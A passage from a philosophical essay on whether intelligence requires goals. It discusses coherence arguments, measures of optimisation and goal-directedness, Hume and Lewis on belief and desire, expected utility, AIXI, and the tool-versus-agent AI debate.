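Shah replies that every agent behaves as though it maximises something, including agents that nobody would call goal-directed. A robot whose motors run off a random number generator only twitches, but its twitching is optimal under a utility function that values all histories equally. The diner's choices are also optimal under a utility function over whole histories that gives its highest value to an evening on which she pays for three swaps and ends where she began. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes more generally that coherence is consistent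 with any behaviour.

The argument from coherence therefore works only if someone first limits what the utility function may depend on. The diner has made a mistake if she cares only about her final slice and her money, but she may not have if she enjoys being served. The theorem does not determine which of these she cares about.

Shah's critics accept the proof but dispute what follows from it. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument technically sound but thinks it overlooks that a system's behaviour will seem goal-directed if a maximiser is a good model of it. That is plausible, but the conclusion then depends less on the theorem than on when a maximiser is a good model.

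Grace gives the better reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She takes goal-directed behaviour to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence creates pressure towards it. A diner who cares about her money and notices the loss has her own reason to rank the dishes consistently. Pressure can also come from outside. A trainer who keeps only the programs that end up with the most money will discard any that keep paying to swap back to where they started, even if some utility function would make their behaviour count as optimal.

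This argument seems right about agents that already care about outcomes and about systems that somebody selects for their results. It does little to support the constitutive claim, because it assumes that a system has preferences and then works out what happens to them. The weather mind has no preferences, so although a waiter could perhaps take its pennies, it would lose nothing it valued and would have no reason to change.

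### Searching for the best option

On a strict definition, a system pursues an objective only if it searches through possible actions and picks the one that scores best. The chess program meets this definition. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah agrees that most systems of this kind are goal-directed, though he excludes those with silly scores, such as one that favours actions beginning with the letter A. But he denies that search is necessary, since many people are goal-directed without having a goal built into their brains that they use to choose actions.

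Human choices support his view. In Stanovich and West's studies, some able participants fell for the sunk-cost effect, so they were not picking the best option by any score they would have endorsed. Someone who keeps a promise out of habit or catches a falling cup hardly seems to be comparing outcomes. If intelligence required explicit search at every choice, people would be intelligent only occasionally.

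The same may be true of other animals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, cite recordings from mice whose brains tracked how far they had got through a task. On their reading, a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. A defender of the strict view could answer that progress is always towards something, but tracking progress involves much less than scoring outcomes.

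Shah suggests a looser test, under which a system has a goal when assuming that goal lets an observer predict what it will do in new circumstances. He illustrates this with two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One works through the possible continuations and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result, while the other looks up each position in a table of stored moves. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second keeps making its old moves and loses to almost anyone.

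People usually pass this test. A commuter whose train is cancelled looks for a bus, and an observer who knows where she works can predict that without knowing anything about her brain. The test also avoids the triviality proof in most cases, because an observer can't use the objective "make exactly the moves in this table" to predict behaviour in a situation missing from the table. But Shah admits that he has no theoretical way to separate real goals from contrived ones like this.

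### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky's earlier measure, from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), is based on the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high in a system's preference ordering as the outcome that actually happened. Optimisation power is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share. If 1,024 outcomes are equally likely by chance and the system gets the best one, the share is 1/1,024 and the power is 10 bits. If it gets the sixteenth best, the share is 16/1,024 and the power is 6 bits.

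Whether a system counts as optimising an objective depends on what would have happened otherwise. For example, a swimmer who reaches the beach has achieved little if the tide would have carried her there anyway. The 2023 review *Towards Measures of Optimisation* represents this baseline as a default distribution, which can describe what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action.

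Yudkowsky also has an answer to invented goals. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence. Somebody could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence, which would give the mind 30 bits of optimisation power. But describing what the mind wanted takes as many bits as describing the sequence, so the hypothesis doesn't shorten the description. The utility function in the triviality proof fails for the same reason, since writing it down requires writing down the policy.

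He adds a second condition, that no better description of the system leaves out optimisation. A coin that always lands heads would score 30 bits for a preference for heads, and that preference is short to state. But "it always lands heads" is just as short and predicts just as well, so there is no need to say the coin wants anything.

Optimisation power is a poor guide to intelligence, which Yudkowsky defines as efficient optimisation across many domains. Money can raise the score without making anyone cleverer, as with the gift from Bill Gates. Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* point out that the score can also be too low. A machine whose only goal is that a coin not land heads can score no more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a vast observatory to make sure it is gone.

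Another of their cases is a brilliant machine that has sensors and a power supply but no way to affect anything outside itself. It can think about what it would do, but it steers nothing, so it has no optimisation power. A defender of the constitutive claim can reply that the machine still has an objective and only lacks the means to pursue it. That is a fair reply, but a defender who makes it can no longer use results to test whether a system has an objective.

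Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and keeps doing so after a disturbance. For example, a builder whose wall falls down in the night starts rebuilding it in the morning. The definition doesn't require any part of the system to contain a score, or anyone to identify which part is the agent.

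Flint's criterion usefully distinguishes the weather network's training process, which optimised forecast error, from the finished network, which does not. If somebody had altered some of the network's numbers at random during training, the learning process would have gone back to reducing the errors. After training, the same damage would stay. The criterion is broad, though, and even a marble in a bowl meets it, because the marble rolls back to the bottom from wherever somebody puts it.

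### When a goal is the best explanation

Sutton took his test for whether a thermostat has a goal from Dennett, who holds that an observer may ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps predict it. An observer can predict an alarm clock from its physical parts or its design, but neither method works well for a chess grandmaster. The observer can predict her moves much better by assuming that she knows the game and wants to win. Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance.

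This criterion excludes the stone, since "it wants to stay put" adds nothing to "it stays put". But it also makes whether a system has a goal depend on how much the observer knows. Yudkowsky points out that a sufficiently powerful mind might model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine and have no use for talk of human wants. If having a goal just means being usefully described as having one, people would have no goals relative to that mind. On the constitutive claim, they would also have no intelligence, although nothing about them had changed. A defender could reply that the pattern in people's behaviour is still there for anyone to observe, but then having a goal depends on the pattern itself, and the definition must specify how strong that pattern has to be.

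*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, where "entropy" means randomness. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right.

The calculation starts with a guess at the mouse's goal, such as getting the cheese. For every success rate the mouse could have, it uses the most random behaviour with that rate as a prediction, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill. It then finds which prediction best fits the mouse's actual behaviour and measures how much better that prediction is than a blind guess.

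Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.9 and the other move 0.1. The average logarithm of the probability it gives the mouse's actual move is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. If the prediction gave each move a probability of one half, the average would be −1. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, about 0.53 bits.

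| How often the mouse picks the better option | Goal-directedness in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 0% | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues calculate 0.19 for the 80 per cent case and 0.69 for a perfect mouse. They use natural logarithms, so the values in bits are 0.28 and 1.

The bottom rows follow from the definition, though they may look like an error. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs towards it, and equally unlikely to be doing so by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest that anyone who objects can make scores negative for doing worse than chance. The same choice came up with the mirrored agent that avoided rewards. The unsigned score seems better here, because a mouse that reliably avoids cheese also appears to have an aim.

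They also tested the measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. When they made a good policy act increasingly at random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area, the best policy's score for the stated goal also fell, because reaching a target that is hard to miss is weak evidence of aiming for it. But the score stayed high when the calculation searched for a goal instead of using the stated one, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to be aiming for those in particular.

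The measure gives zero for any goal that a system cannot affect. The weather network scores zero for the goal of making it sunny, since its forecasts don't affect the weather. A good network could score highly for the goal of matching its forecast to the temperature, since its output does affect that match. A predictor's score therefore depends on which variables the person applying the measure chooses. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. In the extreme case, the triviality proof applies again, because every deterministic policy gets a perfect score for the goal of producing its own actions. They avoid this by considering goals that concern something other than the actions themselves.

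The score also covers only situations in which someone has observed the system. The two noughts-and-crosses programs would get the same score until the rules changed. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat their measure as evidence about goals, and they warn that a low score can mean that nobody thought to test for the right goal.

### Optimising without intelligence

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools, closing a switch that starts the boiler. When the room warms up, the strip straightens and the boiler stops. If the unheated room would be equally likely to settle at any of 32 temperatures, a thermostat that brings it to the best one exerts 5 bits of optimisation power. If someone opens a window, the temperature drops and then recovers, so the thermostat meets Flint's criterion. By MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the thermostat scores the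 full 1 bit for a choice between on and off if it always chooses correctly.

Few people would call a thermostat intelligent, even though it has a very clear target. It cannot learn that a window is open or work out why. Legg and Hutter's measure would rate it poorly because it does well in so few environments.

Natural selection is a more impressive case, since it produced eyes and wings. Suppose that 1 per cent of a bacterial population carries a variant that leaves 10 per cent more descendants per generation than the rest. The ratio of carriers to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so carriers are in the majority after 49 generations. The variant becomes more common only because it leaves more copies, and nothing in the process foresees this or compares the variants.

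Shah observes that before anyone understood natural selection, people attributed the complexity of living things to an intelligent designer. Once biologists had the mathematics, they could predict such things as how long a change would take, which they could not do from the idea of optimising for reproduction alone. Shah gives this as one example of a wider habit of calling a process intelligent before people know how it works. Calling natural selection a slow and wasteful kind of intelligence would stretch the word to cover a process that has no model of anything.

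These cases don't refute the constitutive claim, which says that an objective is necessary for intelligence, not that it is sufficient. They do weaken the idea that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. The thermostat would start to look intelligent if it had a model of the house, could learn from its mistakes and could reason about what would happen if the boiler failed, even if its goal stayed the same. If those additions make the difference, it is fair to ask whether they would still amount to intelligence without the goal.

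### Whether goals are there to be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, any score measures how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less damaging than they suggest. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, and a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero in the first case, and in the second too if being swallowed has the same value on either route. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest score available, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. But if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, zero is the right answer, because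 someone watching a mouse in an empty maze can't tell whether it wants cheese.

They have a stronger argument about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a wide margin. Further tests can rule out some descriptions, but others will always fit. This makes it hard to say which goal a system has, but it does less to undermine the claim that the system has one, since the mouse wants something under every description.

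Looking inside a system may not show whether it is optimising an objective. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because many different sets of numbers can serve the same goal. They concede that the fault may lie in the classifiers. The experiment also tested whether a classifier could tell two tasks apart, which is different from testing whether a system has a goal at all.

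*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) takes the opposite view and proposes intervening on a system to test whether some mechanism in it stores and stabilises information about a goal. With the thermostat, for example, turning the dial from 20 to 18 changes the temperature the house settles at, and changing almost anything else about the house does not, so there is a good case that the dial setting stores the target. No such test yet exists for a human brain, and attempts to measure goal-directedness in language models have mostly relied on behaviour.

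If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, every version of the constitutive claim makes intelligence depend on the observer, which was a problem for Sutton's definition. Two people could then disagree about whether a surgeon was intelligent without either being mistaken. A follower of Dennett might accept that, but someone who thinks intelligence is a real feature of minds could not.

This view would also weaken the best example offered by those who deny that intelligence requires an objective, a mind that understands the weather and wants nothing. That it wants nothing would no longer be a plain fact, because an observer who found it useful to treat the mind as aiming at accuracy would be as entitled to do so as one who did not. Both observers would still agree on how many of its forecasts were correct, since they could check them against the same thermometer.

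## Knowing and wanting: whether belief can exist without desire

The weather mind is supposed to know a great deal and want nothing. Some philosophers think such a mind is impossible, because to believe something is partly to be ready to act on it, and nobody acts without wanting something. If they are right, a mind with no wants would have no beliefs and so no knowledge. The opposing view, that knowing and wanting are separate, comes mainly from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume.

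Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason alone never moves anybody to act. Reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as arithmetic does, or works out from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will settle a debt. Knowledge of causes shows people how to get what attracts them or avoid what repels them. Anyone indifferent to both a cause and its effect would have no reason to care about the connection.

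Hume argues that reason cannot resist a desire, because doing so would take a motivating force, which reason lacks. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," he writes. In his view, a passion is unreasonable only when it comes with a mistaken judgment. Someone who wants a fruit because she thinks it is delicious stops wanting it when she learns that it tastes foul. But a preference that involves no such mistake is not contrary to reason, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger.

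If Hume is right, knowledge alone never amounts to a desire. In a later restatement, he says that facts which excite neither desire nor aversion leave people indifferent, whether or not they know them. So he thinks somebody can know a fact without caring about it, and the weather mind would be in that position with every fact it knew. The step from some facts to all of them needs more support, though, just as the fact that any one player can sit out a football match doesn't show that they all can.

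Hume also had a more general reason. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) explains that he rejected necessary connections between distinct things and held that no belief requires a corresponding desire, even in a perfectly rational person. If beliefs and desires are wholly distinct, a mind could lose all its desires and keep its beliefs, but Hume's opponents deny that they are wholly distinct.

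### Direction of fit

Later philosophers describe belief and desire as differing in direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down "butter", that mistake is in the detective's notes.

A belief is like a record of what a shopper bought, and a desire is like the shopping list. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if and only if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be as the person wants it.

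This supports separability, because the weather mind needs only states like the detective's notes. Its forecast of rain in Lisbon on Thursday is true if it rains there that day, whatever anyone wishes. Law's *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* states the Humean position in a strong form: a person may believe anything at all but will act only if a separate desire contributes.

Direction of fit shows that believing and wanting are different, but not that either can exist alone. Buying and selling are also different, yet nobody can buy anything unless somebody sells it.

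### The argument that a mind without wants has no beliefs

The main argument against separability starts from what beliefs do. In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey compared a belief to a map that its owner steers by. Robert Stalnaker later defined belief in terms of action and desire, and Donald Davidson argued that nobody can ascribe beliefs to a creature without also ascribing desires to it. Put together, their ideas suggest this argument:

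1. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would serve one's wants if it were true.
2. If a being has no wants, no way of acting would serve its wants better than any other.
3. So a being with no wants has no disposition of this kind.
4. So it has no beliefs.

The opening premise mentions wants because no single action follows from a belief until somebody specifies what the believer wants. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, remembers where the umbrella is and thinks it will help. Someone with the same belief who enjoyed getting soaked would leave it at home.

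Whether the argument succeeds depends on which wants the premise refers to. If it refers to the wants a being has now, the conclusion follows, but the premise comes close to assuming it. If it refers to any wants a being might come to have, the weather mind could still have the disposition, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

Suppose engineers gave the weather mind a body and a wish to stay dry, but no new information about the weather. It would take an umbrella on Thursday. If they had instead given it a wish to get wet, it would have gone out without one. In both cases it would use the same forecast, which it had before it wanted anything.

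A defender of the argument could say that this describes a different being. A block of wood isn't disposed to cut bread just because a carver could make it into a knife. But the carver has to change the wood's shape, which cutting depends on, while the engineers could leave the weather mind's forecasting exactly as it was. The same reasoning wouldn't show that an encyclopedia has beliefs, because it can guide action only if a reader looks things up and works out what follows, and the weather mind does this itself.

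The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two further cases that challenge equating belief with a disposition to outward behaviour. A president's sycophant may always act as if she thought him wise while privately believing the opposite. A patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, has beliefs that he cannot show. Neither case shows that belief can exist without desire, because the sycophant and the patient both want things. Even Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers, who think about the weather but cannot act, have hopes about it.

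### Feeling and inferring

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, agrees that believing is a matter of dispositions, but he includes dispositions to feel and think as well as to act. In his example, Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge, is disposed to go to the fridge if he wants a beer, to feel surprised if he finds none there, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel calls this cluster of dispositions a stereotype. To believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

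The weather mind could match much of the stereotype for believing that it will rain on Thursday:

| Disposition | Could the weather mind have it? |
|---|---|
| Take an umbrella on Thursday | Only if it came to want to stay dry |
| Answer "yes" when somebody asks whether it will rain | Yes, if it answers automatically |
| Conclude that the streets will be wet | Yes, if drawing a conclusion needs no want |
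| Feel surprised if Thursday is dry | Only if it is conscious |

Schwitzgebel also allows that a believer may have an excuse for not behaving as expected. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but be too stingy to offer his guest one, or he may keep quiet because speaking would set off a bomb. Neither excuse makes it less accurate to say that he has the belief. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could identify every excuse, but he considers whether the exception is confined to particular circumstances. Without the bomb, Joe would again behave as someone with that belief would.

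The weather mind's lack of wants resembles an excuse in one way, because the mind would show the missing behaviour if it were given a want. But the lack is not limited to particular circumstances, since the mind never wants anything. On Schwitzgebel's account, it is reasonable to say either that the mind believes or that it is somewhere between believing and not believing. Either verdict is enough to reject the claim that a being with no wants cannot have beliefs to any degree.

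However, Schwitzgebel's account does not prove that the weather mind believes. He lets the person ascribing a belief decide which dispositions matter most, and people form their stereotypes mainly by observing others who want things. Someone who cares mostly about guiding action could reasonably give the missing umbrella a lot of weight.

Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, denies that belief is a disposition. Hunter thinks a belief puts a person in a position to do, think and feel things in light of how she takes the world to be, much as visiting London puts Tamar in a position to walk along Regent Street. Tamar could already walk before she arrived, so she has gained an opportunity, not an ability. If she walks to Covent Garden because the Tube has a station there, her reason for walking reveals her belief, but the walking itself does not.

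The weather mind seems to be at least partly in that position, because it can think about floods in light of its belief about rain. But Hunter holds that only rational beings have beliefs, and that being rational means being able to act in light of how things are or might be. So he would count the weather mind as a believer only if it could act in this way, whether or not it ever did.

Hunter also has an unusual view of wanting. He thinks that to want something is to lack something one needs to be good in some way. A plant in a dark corner wants sunlight. In this sense, a weather mind with a broken barometer might want a new one even if it pursued nothing. Such a want differs from a pursued objective because it depends on what a thing needs, not on how it chooses.

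Hunter uses these ideas to describe rational action that doesn't involve desires, as philosophers usually understand desires. A person thinks that protein would be good for her health, knows that tofu contains protein, and decides to eat some. Her beliefs about what she needs motivate her to eat it, a role Hume gave to passion.

### Whether knowing what is good is enough

The anti-Humean challenge to the weather mind is that beliefs about what is good can move people. On this view, there are facts about what is good, and anyone who knows that something is good thereby wants it. A mind that knew everything would know these facts, so it must have goals.

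This would be an important result, but it would not establish the constitutive claim that all intelligence requires goals, because it applies only to a mind that knows everything, or at least knows what is good. The weather mind might understand every storm on Earth without having an opinion on whether storms are good. The argument would then show only that a particular kind of knowledge produces goals.

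David Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, defends Hume against one version of the challenge. He imagines a member of a department voting on two job candidates. Neiss is an affable old friend of hers, while Meane is disagreeable but slightly better at philosophy. She reluctantly votes for Meane because she believes that appointing him would be good, all things considered, so her belief seems to have overridden her desire.

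Lewis replies that she has another desire, to hire the best candidate. It is a "cold" desire, which brings no enthusiasm, whereas her desire to work with Neiss is "warm". Hume had made a similar point about what he called calm passions, such as kindness to children, which people mistake for reason because they cause so little disturbance. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* describes somebody who gets no pleasure from going to work and so denies wanting to go, although she does want to go so that she can pay her rent.

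The reply is plausible, but it makes "desire" a very broad word. According to *Doing What Is Best*, Lewis claims the right to use it for every state that moves people. Only desires can then move anyone, by definition, but some beliefs about goodness may also be desires. Lewis therefore needed a further argument, which he took from decision theory.

He considers the thesis that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. He calls this Desire as Belief and writes it as an equation:

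V(A) = C(Å)

In the voter's case, A is the proposition that Meane gets the job, and Å is the proposition that this would be good. V(A) is how much she values A, and C(Å) is how confident she is of Å, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If she is 60 per cent confident that appointing Meane would be good, she must value his appointment at 0.6.

Hájek and Pettit set out two refutations by Lewis, of which the later is simpler. Suppose the voter learns that Meane has got the job. How much she values his getting it should stay the same, Lewis assumes, because that value always concerned only the situations in which he gets it. But her confidence that it is good should now equal the confidence she previously had on the supposition that he would get it. So if the equation is to hold both before and after she learns the news, these two must be equal:

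C(Å) = C(Å given A)

A rational person's beliefs can easily violate this equality. For example, suppose the voter discovers that the dean, who can block appointments, tends to block the good ones. She then becomes more confident that, if Meane does not get the job, appointing him would have been good.

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 0.3 | 0.3 |
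| Meane gets the job, and this is not good | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Meane does not get it, but it would have been good | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Meane does not get it, and it would not have been good | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Before the discovery, her confidence that the appointment would be good is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Supposing that Meane gets the job, it is 0.3 / 0.5, which is also 0.6. After it, her overall confidence is 0.7, but supposing that he gets the job, it is still 0.6. Desire as Belief would require her to value the appointment at both 0.7 and 0.6. Hájek and Pettit add that weakening the thesis to near-equality doesn't help, because the gap can be large.

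Other philosophers have questioned the proof. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, object to the assumption that learning A leaves A's value unchanged, which they say is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis uses, but they still refute some versions of Desire as Belief without it. Campbell, in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, argues that the proof is unsound by principles Lewis accepts. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests that an anti-Humean could avoid the refutation by adopting a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would bring about, or by saying that the proof applies only to extremely idealised people.

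Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes another way to connect desire with goodness, in which a rational person wants things in proportion to their expected goodness. If a holiday has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 5 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 10, its expected goodness is 6. The proposal allows for degrees of goodness, and Broome argues that it is consistent with decision theory and that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it.

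Hájek and Pettit find another way around Lewis's proof, which assumes that Å is the same proposition whoever considers it and however her mind changes. But "good" may work more like "here", which refers to different places depending on who is speaking. If what counts as good depends partly on the person's own state of mind, then Å can change when her beliefs change, and the proof fails. Lewis thought this was an easy win that anti-Humeans should not welcome, because such a proposition need not imply that anything is objectively good.

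The loophole also does little to rule out a mind without goals. If what is good for a mind depends on what it already wants, then nothing may be good for a mind that wants nothing, and it could know this without acquiring a goal. To show that every complete knower must have goals, an anti-Humean would have to show that there is a kind of goodness that does not depend on the knower's wants and that motivates anyone who recognises it.

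Lewis did not refute every view of that kind, and he claimed only to oppose one sort of anti-Humean. But ordinary experience counts against the idea that knowing what is good is always enough to make someone want it. A rich man may sincerely believe that it would be good to give away half his fortune and have no wish to do it. An anti-Humean can reply that the man is being irrational, but the man may understand the case for giving as well as anyone does, so it is hard to see what knowledge he lacks.

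### Probability and utility

Decision theory also keeps belief and desire apart, using probability to represent how strongly someone believes a proposition and utility to represent how strongly she desires it. In the Humean picture described by Bradley and List (2008) in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, the strength of a belief is the weight the proposition has in her representation of the world, and the strength of a desire is how much she prefers the proposition to be true. Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, reads Hume as holding that people's actions serve their values according to their degrees of belief.

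The expected utility of an act is the sum, over every way the world might be, of the probability of that state multiplied by the utility of doing the act in it:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(act, state)

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain. Taking an umbrella has a utility of 5 for her if it rains and 7 if it is dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8. Going without one has a utility of 0 if it rains and 14 if it is dry, for an expected utility of 5.6, so she takes the umbrella. If she stopped minding the rain, she would go without, but she could still think the chance of rain was 60 per cent.

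Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the same structure. It chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, which gives it the best possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. It forms its expectations by combining the predictions of the environments in that measure, using the same weights, which favour environments with short programs, and dropping any environment that conflicts with what it has observed.

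In a toy version with two environments, a 2-bit program keeps a lamp on every day and a 3-bit program turns it on every other day, starting today. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. If the lamp is on today, both programs fit, so the chance that it will be on tomorrow is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8) = 2/3. An agent rewarded for sitting in the light would use this estimate and go to the lamp, while one rewarded for sitting in the dark would use the same estimate and go elsewhere.

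In Hutter's original version of AIXI, rewards are part of what the agent observes, so it predicts them in the same way as it would predict a temperature. The reward has a special role only when AIXI chooses an action. Someone could therefore replace the reward with another score and keep the rule for making predictions, although the agent might then act differently and learn different things.

Without the step that chooses actions, AIXI would be a predictor with no objective over outcomes. Prediction without a goal is therefore mathematically coherent, but this does not show that anyone could build a practical version, since no computer can run AIXI or its exact predictor.

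### What choices reveal

Probability and utility are separate in the formula, but an observer may be unable to separate them by watching what somebody does. Ana's friend Bruno thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance of rain, but his utilities are twice Ana's for every outcome in the rain and 4/7 of hers for every outcome in dry weather.

| Person and act | Utility if it rains | Utility if it is dry | Expected utility |
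|---|---|---|---|
| Ana takes an umbrella | 5 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Ana goes without | 0 | 14 | 5.6 |
| Bruno takes an umbrella | 10 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Bruno goes without | 0 | 8 | 5.6 |

Bruno's probability of rain is half of Ana's, but his utilities in the rain are double hers. His probability of dry weather is 0.7 and hers is 0.4, but his utilities in dry weather are 4/7 of hers, and 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4. Every act therefore has the same expected utility for both of them, so they will always make the same choices.

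Offering them a bet does not help. Suppose they can choose between a euro if it rains and a euro if it stays dry. For Ana, a euro has a utility of 1 in either case, so she prefers the bet on rain, with an expected utility of 0.6 against 0.4. For Bruno, a euro has a utility of 2 in the rain, perhaps because he needs a taxi, and 4/7 in dry weather. His expected utilities are also 0.6 and 0.4, so he bets on rain too, although he thinks it will probably be dry.

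Ana and Bruno can still have the same preferences after seeing new evidence. If they both see a cloud that is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather, Ana's probability of rain rises to 75 per cent and Bruno's to about 46 per cent. Their expected utilities are no longer equal, but they still rank every act in the same order.

An observer can break the tie by assuming that a euro is worth the same to Bruno whatever the weather. This is often reasonable, but it is an assumption about what he wants. Hájek and Pettit note a related difficulty in the decision theory Lewis uses, where several pairs of probabilities and values can represent the same person equally well.

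Davidson was therefore right to the extent that nobody can infer a person's beliefs from their choices without assuming something about their desires. But this only limits what we can learn from choices. A rectangle has a definite length and width even if someone who knows only that its area is 12 square metres can't tell whether it measures 3 by 4 or 2 by 6.

A strict follower of Ramsey could reply that a belief is nothing more than its effect on choices, so Ana and Bruno do not really disagree about the rain. This seems wrong, since Ana expects wet streets tomorrow and Bruno does not, and a downpour would surprise him more than her. If somebody asks them for the chance of rain, she will say 60 per cent and he will say 30. The follower of Ramsey can treat these answers as further choices, which might also depend on what the speakers want, but would still have to explain away their expectations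 and surprise.

If Ana valued every outcome equally, all her acts would have the same expected utility, and her choices would not show how likely she thought rain was. She could still give rain a probability of 0.6, and that would constrain her other beliefs. If she thought the river floods on one rainy day in ten, she would have to put the chance of a flood at 6 per cent or more.

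## Whether finding things out requires pursuing a goal

Ana can stop minding the rain and keep her estimate of how likely it is, but she first had to form that estimate. She may have compared two forecasts or remembered what similar clouds brought last week. She used a few relevant facts rather than going through everything she knows, and some researchers think no mind can pick out relevant facts well without an objective.

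Their argument starts from the fact that thinking takes time and energy. A thinker could always follow far more trains of thought, run more tests and look at more data than it has time for, so it must choose among them. One choice is better than another only by some objective, so a thinker that chooses well is optimising. If the argument is sound, the weather mind must optimise something whenever it works out a difficult forecast, even though it doesn't care about the weather.

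### Choosing what to think about

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how a machine could make this selection. They treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in what the machine goes on to do, minus the loss from the time it takes.

Suppose a driver can take a coast road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a hill road, which is equally likely to take 22 or 42. The hill road averages 32 minutes, so without more information she should take the coast road. If she checks the traffic report first, half the time she will take the hill road in 22 minutes, and otherwise she will take the coast road in 30. Her average falls to 26. The check saves an average of 4 minutes of driving, so its net value is 3 minutes if it takes 1 minute, and minus 2 minutes if it takes 6.

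If the hill road took either 31 or 33 minutes, checking would be worthless, because she would take the coast road either way. Being unsure about something is not in itself a reason to think about it. In each case, the value of checking depends on her wish to arrive soon. If she were not going anywhere, she would have no more reason to check the roads than to count the leaves on a tree.

The weather mind has no destination either, but it could choose computations by how much they improve its accuracy. If another hour of computing would cut its expected error for Lisbon from 3 degrees to 1, and for Porto from 2 degrees to 1.5, it should spend the hour on Lisbon. A mind that chose its computations this way would be optimising an objective, although one about its own forecasts.

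No thinker can make every selection like this, however, because working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. The driver could ask whether the traffic report is worth checking, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald knew about this regress and proposed estimating the value quickly instead of calculating it exactly. At some level, a thinker has to follow a rule without scoring the alternatives.

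Following a rule can be a good way to select. An experienced forecaster may look at the pressure first and the wind second, out of habit, and never compare this order with any other. Her habit is good only by some standard, as the argument requires, and perhaps her teacher chose it because it meets that standard. But then the objective may be the teacher's and not hers. The argument has a gap because an objective can make one selection better than another even if the thinker who selects does not pursue it.

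### Tools and agents

A similar question came up in the early 2010s, in a debate about what kind of AI people should build. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed what he called tool AI. In his account, an agent works out which action would score best on some measure and then performs it, while a tool does the same calculation but displays the result for a person to use or ignore. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one, but has no reason to trick anybody into taking it. He thought even a very capable AI could work like this, with no motivation at all.

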